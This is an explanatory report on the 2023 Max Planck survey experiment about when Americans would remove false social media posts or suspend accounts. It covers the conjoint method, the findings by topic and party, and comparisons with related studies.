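# The 2023 Max Planck study of how Americans weigh free speech against harmful misinformation

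## The question the study asked and how the experiment worked

*Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey experiment in which 2,564 Americans decided whether to remove false or misleading social media posts and whether to suspend the accounts that posted them. Respondents chose to remove the posts in about two thirds of the cases they judged and to suspend the accounts in a little under half. Republicans were less willing than Democrats to do either.

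The paper came out online on 7 February 2023 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a US journal that covers all the sciences. Four of the seven authors, Anastasia Kozyreva, Stefan Herzog, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and Ralph Hertwig, worked at the Center for Adaptive Rationality, part of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. The other three were Stephan Lewandowsky, a cognitive psychologist at Bristol; Mark Leiser, who taught internet law at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam; and Jason Reifler of the politics department at Exeter. The Volkswagen Foundation paid for the study.

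### Legal speech and private rule-makers

Content moderation means a platform's decisions about which posts stay up and which accounts it penalises. The law settles some of these decisions, for instance when someone uses a platform to sell illegal drugs or promote terrorism. It rarely settles what to do about harmful misinformation, because most of these false or misleading claims are legal to publish. Governments in liberal democracies hesitate to ban them, so the platforms make the rules. Kozyreva and colleagues point out that this gives a few unelected people at profit-driven companies a great deal of power over speech. Much of the enforcement is also automatic, and the software sometimes deletes acceptable posts and misses posts that break the rules.

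The large platforms had long said they did not want to be arbiters of truth, but their policies changed around 2020. Meta dropped its policy of allowing Holocaust denial, Twitter soon did the same, and most of the big platforms promised to remove or limit false claims about COVID-19. After Donald Trump and his allies spread false claims about the 2020 presidential election, culminating in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, most major platforms suspended his accounts. People argued fiercely about whether the companies had gone too far. In the Max Planck Society's press release for the study, *Free speech vs. harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva described such debates as "largely uninformed by empirical evidence". Nobody had systematically asked the public which posts it would take down, and why.

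The authors present arguments for and against restricting misinformation. Anyone with the power to punish falsehood may use it against opponents. In March 2022, for example, the Russian parliament approved prison terms of up to 15 years for "fake" information about the war in Ukraine. Fear of punishment may also keep people from saying things that are legal. An older argument against restrictions is that bad ideas lose out in open competition with good ones. In response, the authors cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who holds that the marketplace of ideas leads many people to accept falsehoods. They also cite an experiment in which exposure to vaccine misinformation lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by more than 6 percentage points in Britain and the United States. Their other arguments for restrictions are John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which permits limits on liberty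 to prevent harm to others, and the more recent idea that a right to speak is not a right to unlimited reach.

Kozyreva and colleagues call the problem a moral dilemma, in the philosophical sense of a situation in which someone ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. Most experiments on moral dilemmas use some version of the trolley problem, where a person can sacrifice one life to save five, so both outcomes can be measured in lives. A moderator who deletes an antivaccination post gives up some freedom of expression for some protection of public health, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. The harm is also hard to measure. The researchers therefore studied which features of a case lead people to give up one value for the other, rather than looking for a correct answer.

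### The cases and the two questions

They used a conjoint experiment, a survey that randomly varies several features of a described case at once to measure how each affects people's choices. Market researchers have used conjoint methods since the 1970s. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto gave political scientists a version that relies on randomisation rather than a model of how people decide. They objected that ordinary survey experiments often change several things together. If one group reads about a Russian immigrant and another about a Mexican one, with a different name, face and country of origin, researchers can't tell which difference affected the answers. Varying each feature independently lets them separate the effects.

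In the Max Planck study every case had seven such features, or attributes. Each attribute could take one of several values, or levels.

| Attribute | What varied from case to case |
|---|---|
| Person | Who was behind the account |
| Partisanship | That person's political side |
| Number of followers | From under 100,000 to over 1,000,000 |
| Misinformation topic | Election denial, antivaccination, Holocaust denial or climate change denial |
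| Level of falseness | Misleading or completely false |
| Pattern of behaviour | First offence or repeated offence |
| Severity of harm | None, medium or severe consequences |

The attributes combine to make 1,728 possible cases. Topic, falseness, pattern of behaviour and severity give 48 combinations (4 × 2 × 2 × 3), and the three attributes of the account multiply that by 36.

In one case on election denial, a Republican with more than a million followers has posted messages denying that Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election. The messages are completely false, and this person has posted such things before. Afterwards, "a violent demonstration occurred, five people died, and 150 protesters were detained." The respondent also learns who the person is. In a milder version, the demonstration is nonviolent, and in the mildest, the posts have no harmful consequences.

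The respondent then answered two questions. The first, "What would you do with the posts?", had the options "remove the posts" and "do nothing". The second, "What would you do with this user's account?", had the options "suspend the account indefinitely", "suspend the account temporarily", "issue a warning" and "do nothing". For their main analysis, the authors grouped the two kinds of suspension together and counted a warning as doing nothing.

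Respondents saw one case at a time and could choose removal in every case or in none, so a removal rate of 60% or 70% gives some indication of how much removal people wanted. In many other conjoint experiments, people choose between two profiles side by side, such as two candidates for president, so half of all profiles are chosen regardless of people's preferences.

The design also removes a difficulty that real moderators face, because each scenario states what harm followed from the posts. Outside a survey, it is seldom clear whether a post caused any harm. The paper lists this among the study's limitations. The answers show what people would do if they knew the consequences, although moderators usually have to act before any occur.

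Each person judged 16 cases, four random variations on each of the four topics, and gave two answers per case. This produced 41,024 judgements, or 40,845 after missing responses were dropped. In this report, an evaluation is one respondent's judgement of one case, and most of the study's percentages are shares of evaluations. Respondents chose to remove the posts in 66% of evaluations. The Max Planck Society instead reported that 66 percent of respondents said they would delete the posts, and the University of Exeter's *Research finds public broadly favour taking action* presents the figure in much the same way. The share of evaluations doesn't show how opinion is divided among people. Two thirds of Americans might remove everything and the rest nothing, which would leave a platform facing two hostile camps. The same figure could also mean that every American would remove two cases in three,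 and so broadly agree that the decision depends on the case.

Before this task, respondents gave their demographic details and political attitudes. Afterwards, they rated how severe they found the outcomes and how accurate they thought several factual claims were. They chose between free speech and stopping disinformation both before and after the task. The only attention check asked how many scenarios they would see, and the answer was in bold type on the same page. Those who got it wrong could not continue.

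### Marginal means and average marginal component effects

Each of the 1,728 possible cases received only about 24 evaluations on average, too few to compare individual cases usefully. The analysis instead uses two kinds of averages.

A marginal mean is the share of evaluations ending in a given choice when an attribute has a given level, averaged over all other attributes. If *Y* is 1 when a respondent removes the posts and 0 when not, and *T* is the attribute in question, the marginal mean of level *t* is

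$$MM(t) = E(Y \mid T = t)$$

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the change in the probability of a choice when one attribute moves from its reference level to another, again averaged over all other attributes. Write *t*₀ for the reference level, *t*₁ for the new level, *R* for the remaining attributes and *p*(*r*) for the probability of a particular combination *r* of them. For a design with one case at a time, the definition that Hainmueller and colleagues proposed comes down to

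$$AMCE(t_1, t_0) = \sum_{r} \left( E(Y \mid T = t_1, R = r) - E(Y \mid T = t_0, R = r) \right) p(r)$$

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the difference in how often people remove two cases that are alike except for the attribute of interest, averaged over every combination of the other attributes. When a computer draws each attribute independently of the others, the AMCE equals the difference between two marginal means.

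An example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose there were only two attributes, each with two levels, all four combinations were equally common, and respondents removed the posts at these rates:

| Invented removal rates | First offence | Repeated offence | Marginal mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 50% | 52% | 51% |
| Severe harm | 54% | 72% | 63% |

Severe harm raises removal by 4 points for first offenders and by 20 points for repeat offenders. The AMCE of severe harm is the average of the two, 12 points, which is also the difference between the marginal means of 63% and 51%.

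The study assigned levels to respondents at random, so a difference of this kind reflects the effect of the attribute rather than of who judged the case. This also assumes that the cases a person has already seen do not change their answer to the next one. That assumption could fail here because each respondent judged four cases on the same topic, and someone who has just read about five deaths may take a peaceful demonstration less seriously. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend checking for this by comparing answers to the first task with answers to later ones. They also warn that one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so a researcher who treats them as independent will misjudge the margin of error.

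### What these averages leave out

The 12 points in the invented example depend on the mix of cases. If nine out of ten offenders were first offenders, the same opinions would produce an AMCE of 5.6 points (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20). Hainmueller and colleagues suggest giving every combination equal weight unless there is a good reason not to, but they acknowledge that the analyst chooses the weights. No platform receives all 1,728 kinds of case in equal numbers.

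An AMCE averages effects across respondents, so it can differ in direction from what most of them prefer. In another invented example, seven respondents in ten remove posts from very large accounts 10 points less often than posts from small ones, and the other three remove them 40 points more often. The average effect is plus 5 points, though most respondents lean the other way. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, showed that this can happen even when every respondent is rational. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* defends the AMCE as a meaningful way of adding up individual preferences. The two positions can be reconciled, since an average can be meaningful without showing what the majority prefers. The Max Planck study's claim about a majority depends on the raw shares of evaluations, which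 have the weakness already described, and not on AMCEs.

For the same reason, an AMCE close to zero does not prove that people ignore an attribute. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) gives the example of an immigrant's country of origin, which seemed to make little difference overall but did matter to strongly ethnocentric respondents. Similarly, the 2023 study found that the number of followers had little effect overall, though groups with opposite views on free speech reacted to it in opposite ways.

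Ranking the attributes by the size of their AMCEs shows their relative importance only for the levels that the researchers chose. Severity ran from no consequences to deaths, about as wide a range as there could be, while falseness ran only from "misleading" to "completely false". The number of followers might have ranked higher if it had varied more widely, say from a few dozen to a hundred million. Comparisons between topics also partly reflect differences in consequences, because the researchers wrote separate ones for each topic. Severe harm, for example, meant five deaths in the election scenario and one death in the Holocaust denial scenario.

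Comparing the AMCEs of different groups is even riskier, as Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, showed with published articles. Suppose that Democrats remove posts on topics A, B and C at rates of 75%, 80% and 80%, and Republicans at 45%, 60% and 70% (these numbers are invented too). With A as the reference level, topic B has an AMCE of 5 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, so Republicans look keener on removing it. With C as the reference level, the AMCEs are 0 and minus 10, so Democrats look keener, although only the analyst's choice of baseline has changed. The marginal means show that Democrats remove posts on topic B 20 points more often. Leeper and colleagues recommend marginal means for such comparisons, and Kozyreva and colleagues report both measures for each party.

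### Preregistration and sample

The authors registered the study on the Open Science Framework, a public archive where researchers can record their plans, and included the full questionnaire and a sample-size calculation. They planned a sample large enough to detect quite small effects, of 5 percentage points within a single topic and 2 points with all topics pooled. Their one departure from the plan was to use Leeper's software package cregg, which suited their purposes better, instead of the preregistered cjoint, by Hainmueller and his co-authors. This is a minor concern because the AMCE is a difference between averages whichever package calculates it. Some of the preregistered questions appear only in the appendix, and the authors say the answers do not alter their conclusions.

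The sample deserves more caution because it did not fully match the US population. The polling company Ipsos recruited respondents between 18 October and 3 December 2021 from online panels whose members earn points for taking part. It set quotas for age, gender, education, ethnicity and region, but could not fill them for Hispanics or for people without a high school education. Republicans were also somewhat underrepresented and independents overrepresented. Of the 40,845 evaluations, 47% came from Democrats, 33% from Republicans and 20% from independents, counting people who lean towards a party as its supporters.

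Randomisation makes comparisons between levels fair among the people who took part, but the overall removal rate still depends on the mix of people in the sample. Republicans removed fewer posts than anyone else, so a sample with too few of them will overstate the country's support for removing posts, probably by a small amount, since the authors describe the shortfall as slight. They reported results for each party separately, which deals with the political imbalance but not with the shortage of Hispanic and less educated respondents.

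## What made people remove posts or suspend accounts

### Choices on each topic

Respondents removed posts more often than they suspended accounts. They were most lenient on climate change denial and strictest on Holocaust denial.

| Topic | Removed the posts | Suspended the account |
|---|---|---|
| Holocaust denial | 71% | 51% |
| Election denial | 69% | 49% |
| Antivaccination | 66% | 44% |
| Climate change denial | 58% | 35% |

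These are shares of evaluations, and the last column combines temporary and indefinite suspensions. Warnings made up another 31% to 37% of evaluations, depending on the topic. They were the most common of the four answers but fell well short of half, so Kozyreva and colleagues are mistaken when they write that "the majority of respondents" preferred to issue a warning.

Across all topics, respondents chose to warn the account in 33% of evaluations and suspend it in 45%, according to the Max Planck Society, so they took no action against the account in the remaining 22%. They left the posts up in 34%. Respondents therefore kept the posts online but still warned or suspended the account in at least 12% of evaluations, and removed the posts without suspending the account in at least 21%.

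Measured support for action depends heavily on whether warnings count as action. On election denial, 49% of evaluations ended in a suspension and 31% in a warning. The authors add the two and conclude that even on this issue "80% of respondents prefer taking action over doing nothing", although the figure is a share of evaluations, not of respondents. They assume that a platform will eventually suspend an account that ignores its warning. In their main analysis, though, they count a warning as doing nothing, which leaves 49%. The 80% figure is a reasonable measure of whether people want platforms to react at all, but it overstates support for suspension, because people who chose a warning could have chosen either kind of suspension.

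Kozyreva and colleagues compare their results with an internal Twitter survey from 2019. More than 90% of its international sample supported removing misleading, altered content when someone clearly intended it to cause certain kinds of harm. More than 75% thought that accounts sharing false and misleading information should face a penalty. The 90% figure is higher than any level of support in the 2023 study, but the Twitter question specified bad intent as well as harm.

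### Which features changed the decision

Three attributes had most of the influence. The table gives their AMCEs in percentage points.

| Change in the case | Effect on removal | Effect on suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change denial to Holocaust denial | +13 | +16 |
| No consequences to severe consequences | +9 | +19 |
| First offence to repeated offence | +4 | +17 |

Topic had the largest effect on removal. For suspension the three effects are close together, with severity slightly ahead.

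The other four attributes had relatively little effect: who was behind the account, that person's party, the number of followers, and whether the posts were misleading or completely false. Kozyreva and colleagues infer from the last of these that the public cares less about whether a post is misleading or false than about the harm it may cause. Respondents may also have judged the posts by their topic alone. Someone who reads that an account denies the Holocaust hardly needs a label to know that the claim is false, and is unlikely to find it acceptable because it is labeled "misleading". The label might have mattered more for a topic on which the facts were less familiar.

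Medium consequences led to more removals and suspensions than no consequences on three topics, but made no difference to either decision on election denial. There, the medium consequence was a nonviolent demonstration. When respondents later rated the outcomes, 69% called this demonstration not severe or only slightly severe, while 74% called the violent one very or extremely severe. They were evidently responding to the event itself rather than the severity level the researchers had assigned to it. A peaceful demonstration is also an exercise of free speech, and many people may not regard it as a harm at all.

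The authors acknowledge that the harms are not comparable across topics, though respondents' ratings did rise from none to medium to severe within each one. At the medium level, for example, the Holocaust denial scenario described several anti-Semitic attacks without severe injuries, which is much worse than a peaceful protest. The 13-point gap between climate change denial and Holocaust denial may be partly due to these differences. Comparing only the cases without consequences would come closer to the effect of the topic alone.

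### Why harm and repetition weigh more on accounts

Severe harm had about twice as large an effect on suspending accounts as on removing posts, and repetition had about four times as large an effect. This could be partly because respondents chose to remove the posts in two thirds of evaluations, which left less room for removal to increase than for suspension. But that limit should also have reduced the effect of topic on removal, which was nearly as large as its effect on suspension.

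A better explanation is that past behaviour is more relevant to suspension, which penalises a person and stops them from posting again. Removal is a decision about a message, which is the same whether it is the account's first such post or its tenth. Kozyreva and colleagues compare a repeated offence to character evidence in court, where someone's reputation or criminal record may suggest how they acted.

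Research on moral judgment offers a reason why harm, too, should count more against the account than against the post. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* (2015) describes psychologist Fiery Cushman's model, in which people judge how wrong an act was by what the person believed and wanted, but when they assign blame, they also consider what happened. Murder and attempted murder both involve an intention to kill, for example, but murder brings the heavier punishment. *The Effects of Intent, Outcome, and Causality on Moral Judgments* (2022) likewise says outcomes matter very little when people judge whether an act was wrong or permissible. *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences* (2017) cites evidence that the consequences of accidents matter significantly more to blame and punishment than to judgments of wrongness. One proposed reason is that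 punishment teaches people to change their behaviour.

This research would predict the pattern for severity if respondents treated removal as a judgment about whether a post was acceptable, and suspension as a punishment. It fits the pattern for repetition less well. The study used repeated offences as a proxy for intent, which in Cushman's model affects judgments of wrongness as well as blame, but repetition raised the removal rate by only 4 points. Either people did not see repetition mainly as a sign of intent, or deciding to remove a post differs from judging that someone was wrong to publish it.

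### Did respondents reason from consequences?

Kozyreva and colleagues interpret these results as support for a consequentialist approach to content moderation, which judges whether an action is right by its outcomes. They add that they "did not measure participants' moral attitudes" and that the preferences are merely compatible with such an approach.

The same preferences are compatible with its main rival, retributivism, which *Comparing sentencing judgments of judges and laypeople* (2022) defines as the belief that offenders deserve punishment in proportion to the severity and moral heinousness of what they did. Someone who suspends an account after five people have died may want to prevent more deaths or may think the account holder deserves it, and both motives depend on how severe the harm was. Asking respondents for their reasons might not have settled the question, since laypeople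 do not always appreciate the distinction, according to *What's in the Box?* (2021), a paper on jury deliberation in Canada.

Repetition is just as ambiguous. The authors suggest that it can signal malicious intent, which makes the person more culpable, and that it can add to the harm because more people see the false claim. A third possibility is that someone who has posted such things before may be more likely to do it again, which gives a consequentialist a reason to suspend the account whatever its owner intended.

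The weak effect of follower numbers is some evidence against the consequentialist reading. People whose main aim was to limit harm should have been more willing to act against an account with over a million followers than one with under 100,000, because the larger account's next false post would reach more people. But each case already stated what harm had occurred, so the size of the audience may have seemed irrelevant. This explanation fits decisions to remove existing posts better than decisions to suspend accounts, which mainly affect future posts.

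In *Moral judgment of objectionable online content* (2024), Vahed, Goanta and colleagues tested the role of intent directly. In June 2022 they showed 294 social media users in the European Union 66 images, a third of them morally negative, such as scenes of violence or racist propaganda. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down showed whether the poster approved of the image, and the researchers switched these signs between two groups of participants. Participants could like an image, dislike it, or report it for removal from the internet. They then chose how long to ban the poster, from no ban to a permanent one.

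Participants reported more posts and imposed longer bans when the poster approved of what the image showed. The effect on reports was modest, as 52% of the negative images reported came with approval and 48% with disapproval. The image's content mattered far more. Participants reported 43% of negative images and almost none of the others, and they banned the posters of negative images for an average of 11.5 days, compared with less than half a day for the rest. Because the same images appeared with approval and with disapproval, the difference suggests that people consider intent as well as harm. A consequentialist could still argue that a person who approves of violence is more likely to encourage it.

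### Harms that a moderator could not know

The main objection to the design is that every case states what harm the posts caused, which real moderators seldom know. Even after a riot, it would be hard to show that one account helped cause it. Kozyreva and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for research on how this uncertainty affects people's choices.

The objection weakens the severity estimates most. The 19-point increase in suspensions was a response to harm that respondents took as certain. For posts that a moderator thinks have a 5% chance of contributing to deaths, the increase would shrink to about 1 point (0.05 × 19) if people scaled their response to the probability. But people might regard even a small risk of deaths as reason enough to suspend. The experiment cannot show which is true, because it never varied how likely the harm was.

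Support for removal in general depends much less on the deaths and injuries in the scenarios, which cannot explain most decisions to remove posts. Respondents removed posts in 66% of all evaluations, and severe consequences raised removal by 9 percentage points compared with none. If each level of severity appeared in about a third of cases, and medium consequences raised removal by between 0 and 9 points, then respondents removed posts in roughly 60% to 63% of the cases where no harm followed. The same reasoning gives 32% to 39% for suspension.

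People may still have removed harmless posts because they expected such posts to cause harm in general. They also judged these cases among others that ended in violence. An experiment that never mentioned consequences would avoid this problem.

### Two experiments without stated harms

Two large experiments on abusive posts left out the consequences. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) showed 1,390 Germans and 1,232 Americans eight mock social media exchanges each, 20,976 in all. The paper came out two years after the Max Planck study, but its fieldwork ran from February to April 2019. In each exchange, one user replied to another with a message against women, Muslim immigrants or a political camp. The messages included discrimination, vilification, insults and threats, each in a moderate and an extreme form. The moderate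 insult called the group dumb, and the extreme threat said its members should be killed.

The content of the message had by far the largest effect. Compared with moderate discrimination, an extreme insult raised support for some platform sanction by 34 points, and extreme violence raised it by 55. The identities of the sender and the person attacked made almost no difference, and support rose only 4 points when the person attacked asked the platform to act. Account characteristics also had weak effects in the Max Planck study. The group the message disparaged mattered somewhat more. On a 100-point scale, respondents rated messages about Muslim immigrants 7 points more hateful than messages about conservatives.

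Overall support for intervention was lower than in the Max Planck study. Americans wanted no platform action on 47% of the posts and Germans on 37%, partly because many of the posts were mild. Americans wanted some sanction for 84% of the most violent posts, and Germans for 90%. Even so, no more than 52% of participants wanted the platform to delete a post saying that women should be punched in the face.

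In *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*, Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues (2024) found even less support for removing posts. They recruited Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and showed each person a single post. In their first study, with 5,130 people, the posts were about LGBTQ people, billionaires or the driver of a pickup truck with Christian bumper stickers. Some posts only expressed opposition to the target. Others were uncivil or intolerant, or threatened to punch the person in the face. A second study, with 3,734 people, used Democrats and Republicans as targets.

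Compared with plain opposition, incivility and intolerance each raised support for some form of moderation by about 19 points in the first study. A threat raised it by 42 points in the first study and 52 in the second. As in the other experiments, support for moderation rose with the severity of the post, but it started low. When the target was LGBTQ people, about 11% wanted to remove an uncivil or intolerant post. For a threat, nearly 25% chose removal and another 27% chose to suspend the account. When someone threatened the Christian driver, about 8% chose removal and 6% chose suspension.

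In both experiments, support for action depended on which group a post attacked. Munzert and colleagues found more support for platform action against messages about women and Muslim immigrants than against messages about political camps. In the first study by Pradel and colleagues, 58% of respondents wanted some action when the target was LGBTQ people, 36% when it was the Christian driver and 21% when it was billionaires. Theocharis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, describe the findings on how much the target matters as mixed. Solomon and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, also varied the severity and target of hate speech in a conjoint experiment closely modelled on the Max Planck one.

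The three designs differ in several ways that affect how much support for removal they could find.

| | Kozyreva and colleagues | Munzert and colleagues | Pradel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Descriptions of false or misleading posts | Mock hateful posts | Mock toxic posts |
| Cases per person | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Consequences stated | Yes | No | No |
| Possible answers | Remove the posts or do nothing; a separate question on the account | No action, or any combination of deletion, blocking, and temporary or permanent bans | One of five: do nothing, label, reduce reach, remove, suspend |

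The subject matter probably explains part of the gap. Respondents in the Max Planck study read that the posts were misleading or completely false, while the other respondents had to decide for themselves whether a rude or hateful opinion was unacceptable. The number of cases may also matter. Munzert and colleagues found that people were more inclined to delete posts after the first one they saw, even though they rated the later ones as less hateful. If the same happened over 16 cases of misinformation, it would have raised the removal rate.

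Differences in the samples probably do not explain the low support that Pradel and colleagues found. Their sample overrepresented Democrats, who favour moderation more than Republicans do, so a balanced sample would probably have shown even less support. Kozyreva and colleagues also asked people to imagine making the decision themselves, while Pradel and colleagues asked what companies like Facebook and Twitter should do. This difference probably had a small effect at most. When Vahed and colleagues told half of their participants to act as content moderators, that half reported about 2 percentage points more of the images and imposed nearly the same bans as the other half.

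The answer options may have made a larger difference. In the Max Planck study, people who wanted a warning label on a false post had to choose between removing it and doing nothing. The experiment by Pradel and colleagues included a label as an option, and about 25% chose it for the threat against the Christian driver, three times as many as chose removal. Participants in that experiment could pick only one answer, so those who chose to suspend the account were not counted among those who would remove the post. For the threat against LGBTQ people, about 52% chose either removal or suspension, which is much closer to the removal rates for misinformation than the 25% who chose removal alone.

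## How Republicans, Democrats and independents differed, and why

Democrats removed false posts much more often than Republicans did, but the two groups differed much less in which posts they removed. Democrats left the posts up in only a small minority of evaluations. Republicans split almost evenly between removing posts and leaving them up on three of the four topics, and mostly left climate change denial up. Independents fell between the two parties. Holocaust denial was the only topic on which all three groups removed the posts more often than not. Republicans and independents each chose not to suspend the account in most evaluations.

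Even on Holocaust denial, Democrats and Republicans were 30 percentage points apart in how often they removed posts, according to Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*. Respondents overall removed these posts in 71% of evaluations. Because independents fell between the parties, Democrats must have removed them in roughly 81% to 87% of evaluations and Republicans in roughly 51% to 57%.

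### Which cases moved each group

Most attributes had similar effects on all three groups. Republicans, like Democrats, were more likely to remove posts that had led to deaths than posts that had no consequences. If anything, severe harm raised the removal rate more among Republicans, perhaps because Democrats already removed most posts and their rate had less room to rise.

Kozyreva and colleagues report two exceptions. Democrats were harsher than the other groups on accounts that had posted misinformation before, and the groups reacted differently to audience size. Democrats were 3 percentage points more likely to remove posts and 6 points more likely to suspend accounts when the account had more than a million followers rather than under 100,000. Independents were 5 points more likely to suspend the larger accounts but no more likely to remove their posts, and audience size affected neither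 choice among Republicans.

The researchers had expected people to treat accounts from the other party more harshly, but found no clear sign of this. Democrats were no more likely to remove a post when a Republican had written it, and Republicans did not single out Democrats. Independents suspended Democrats' accounts more often than other accounts, but did not remove Democrats' posts more often. With so many comparisons, this one result could easily be due to chance.

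### Free expression or stopping disinformation

Before the task, respondents had to say whether protecting freedom of expression or preventing the spread of disinformation mattered more to them. Overall, 47% chose freedom of expression. Among Republicans, 64% did, while 66% of Democrats chose preventing disinformation. Unlike most of the study's percentages, these are shares of people. These figures imply that independents split about evenly and that about a third of each party's supporters disagreed with their party's majority.

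People's later decisions were consistent with their answers. Those who put free expression first removed posts about half the time or less, except for Holocaust denial, which they removed more often than not. Those who put stopping disinformation first removed far more posts than they left up. They also suspended accounts more often than not, except for first offences, cases without harmful consequences and climate change denial. Answering the question first may have made people more consistent, since someone who has just chosen free speech may feel they should decide cases the same way.

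Supporters of free expression were less likely to remove a post if the account had many followers, while people who wanted to stop disinformation were more likely to. Kozyreva and colleagues infer that the free expression camp thought large accounts deserved more protection. Both reactions make sense, because a false post with a larger audience can do more harm, but removing it also interferes with more people's access to what someone has said. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they quote, protects the right to receive information as well as to impart it.

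The claim that supporters of free expression were "less likely to penalize accounts with many followers" is too broad, because the evidence for it is limited to removing posts. On suspensions, only the camp that wanted to stop disinformation clearly reacted to audience size.

The split among Republicans may also explain why follower numbers had no effect in that group. About a third of Republicans put stopping disinformation first, and their reactions could have cancelled out the opposite reactions of the rest.

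### Whether Republicans simply believed the claims

A simpler explanation for the party gap is that Republicans removed fewer posts because more of them thought the posts were true. Near the end of the survey, respondents rated one statement on each of the four topics, and the parties disagreed widely on three of them.

| Statement | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2020 election was stolen from Donald Trump | False | 84% | 32% |
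| The approved COVID-19 vaccines can cause infertility | False | 75% | 50% |
| There is an overwhelming scientific consensus that human activity is the leading cause of climate change | True | 78% | 36% |
| History firmly establishes that the Holocaust killed 6 million Jews | False | about 5% | about 5% |

Holocaust denial is the best topic for testing whether differing beliefs about the facts explain the gap between the parties, because hardly anyone in either party denied that the Holocaust happened. Democrats still chose to remove the posts about 30 percentage points more often than Republicans, and differing beliefs can't explain much of that.

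Beliefs did not fully determine decisions on election denial either. Only 32% of Republicans rejected the claim that the election was stolen, but Republicans removed election denial posts in nearly half of their evaluations. Even if the 32% had removed every such post, the other 68% would have had to remove about a quarter of those they evaluated to reach that rate. Some Republicans evidently removed posts whose claim they believed or were unsure about, perhaps because the scenario described the posts as false or because people had died.

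Kozyreva and colleagues then compared respondents who held accurate beliefs on a topic with those who held inaccurate or uncertain ones. Those with accurate beliefs were much more likely to remove posts and penalise accounts, though the difference was far smaller for Holocaust denial. Belief was associated with moderation decisions within the Republican party as well as between the parties. Even among respondents with accurate beliefs, however, Republicans took action less often than Democrats and independents.

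This comparison shows that disagreement over those four statements doesn't account for all of the party gap. It can't show how much of the gap beliefs cause, because the study didn't assign beliefs at random. Republicans who reject the stolen election claim may differ from other Republicans in other ways, such as how much they trust the news or how strongly they identify with their party. A single statement is also a rough measure of someone's beliefs about a topic, since a person can know that the vaccines don't cause infertility and still believe other false claims about them. Respondents also rated the statements after judging 16 cases that described such claims as misleading or false, which may have changed some of their answers.

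The authors also ran a statistical moderation analysis, which estimates how a trait that researchers cannot randomise, such as a person's beliefs, changes the effect of an attribute that they did randomise. They found no clear pattern. In decisions to suspend accounts, people with inaccurate beliefs responded less to severe harm, repeated offences and large audiences. Republicans also responded less than Democrats to repeated offences and large audiences, but not less to severe harm.

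Kozyreva and colleagues treat this as further evidence that beliefs do not explain the party gap. This evidence is weak because the analysis tests how strongly people respond to an attribute, while the gap is in how often they remove posts. If people who believed a claim removed posts 30 percentage points less often than everyone else, whatever the level of harm, severe harm would have the same effect on both groups. The moderation analysis would then find no difference between them, even though belief accounted for the entire 30 points. The results on Holocaust denial and on people with accurate beliefs are better reasons to doubt that beliefs explain the gap.

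### Headlines that favoured one party

Appel and colleagues tried to remove disagreement about the facts by telling people the content was false. Their survey ran in the summer of 2021, a few months before the Max Planck study, with 1,120 Democrats and Republicans from a panel that Ipsos describes as representative. Each person saw two political headlines, one favourable to each party, with a note that third-party fact-checkers had established that both were false. One pro-Republican headline claimed that President Biden had broken his own mask mandate hours after signing it.

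The researchers wanted to separate three possible sources of the party gap. A fact gap is a disagreement about what is true. Party promotion is a wish to keep false content online because it helps one's own side. A preference gap is a difference in wanting false content removed that remains when both parties agree it is false. They estimated the last two with the regression

$$Y_{ia} = \gamma_D D_i + \gamma_R R_i + \beta_D D_i H^D_a + \beta_R R_i H^R_a + \varepsilon_{ia}$$

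*Y* is 1 if person *i* would have the platform remove headline *a*, and 0 otherwise. *D* and *R* mark the person's party, and *H* with a superscript *D* or *R* marks a headline that favours that party. The two γ terms are the parties' removal rates for headlines that favour the other side, and the difference between them is the preference gap. The two β terms measure party promotion, which is how much each party's removal rate changes when a headline favours its own side. ε is the error term.

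| Would remove | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines that favoured Republicans | 75% | 34% |
| Headlines that favoured Democrats | 64% | 34% |

Overall, Democrats would remove 69% of the false headlines and Republicans 34%. Democrats were 11 points less likely to remove headlines that helped their own party, while Republicans treated both kinds alike. The gap between the parties was therefore 41 points on headlines that favoured Republicans and 30 points on those that favoured Democrats. Republicans considered removal censorship in 65% of cases and Democrats in 29%.

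Despite the note about fact-checkers, respondents rated about 20% of the headlines as accurate, and supporters of both parties were more likely to believe headlines that favoured their own side. Appel and colleagues repeated the comparison using only people who rated a headline as inaccurate, and then using only eight headlines that both parties rated, on average, as similarly inaccurate. In both cases Democrats remained nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want removal.

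The last check, a mediation analysis, estimated how much of each effect was due to belief in the headline. Belief accounted for about 62% of the Democrats' leniency towards their own side, leaving roughly 4 points that it did not explain. It accounted for only a small part of the preference gap. These estimates depend on the assumption that no hidden trait affects both what people believe and what they want removed. The researchers found that the preference gap would remain even if that assumption were far off.

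Their experiment is stronger evidence than the belief checks in the Max Planck study, because the researchers gave everyone the same information about what was false. But it still doesn't show what makes up the preference gap. Researchers can't randomly assign people to a party, so the gap includes every difference between Democrats and Republicans other than beliefs about the headline and the side it favours.

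Democrats' leniency towards their own side is compatible with the Max Planck result that respondents did not punish the other party's accounts. Appel and colleagues varied which party the content helped, while Kozyreva and colleagues varied only the account holder's party. A post claiming that Biden lost the election helps Republicans even when a Democrat writes it, so the account holder's party gave respondents little partisan reason to treat the post differently.

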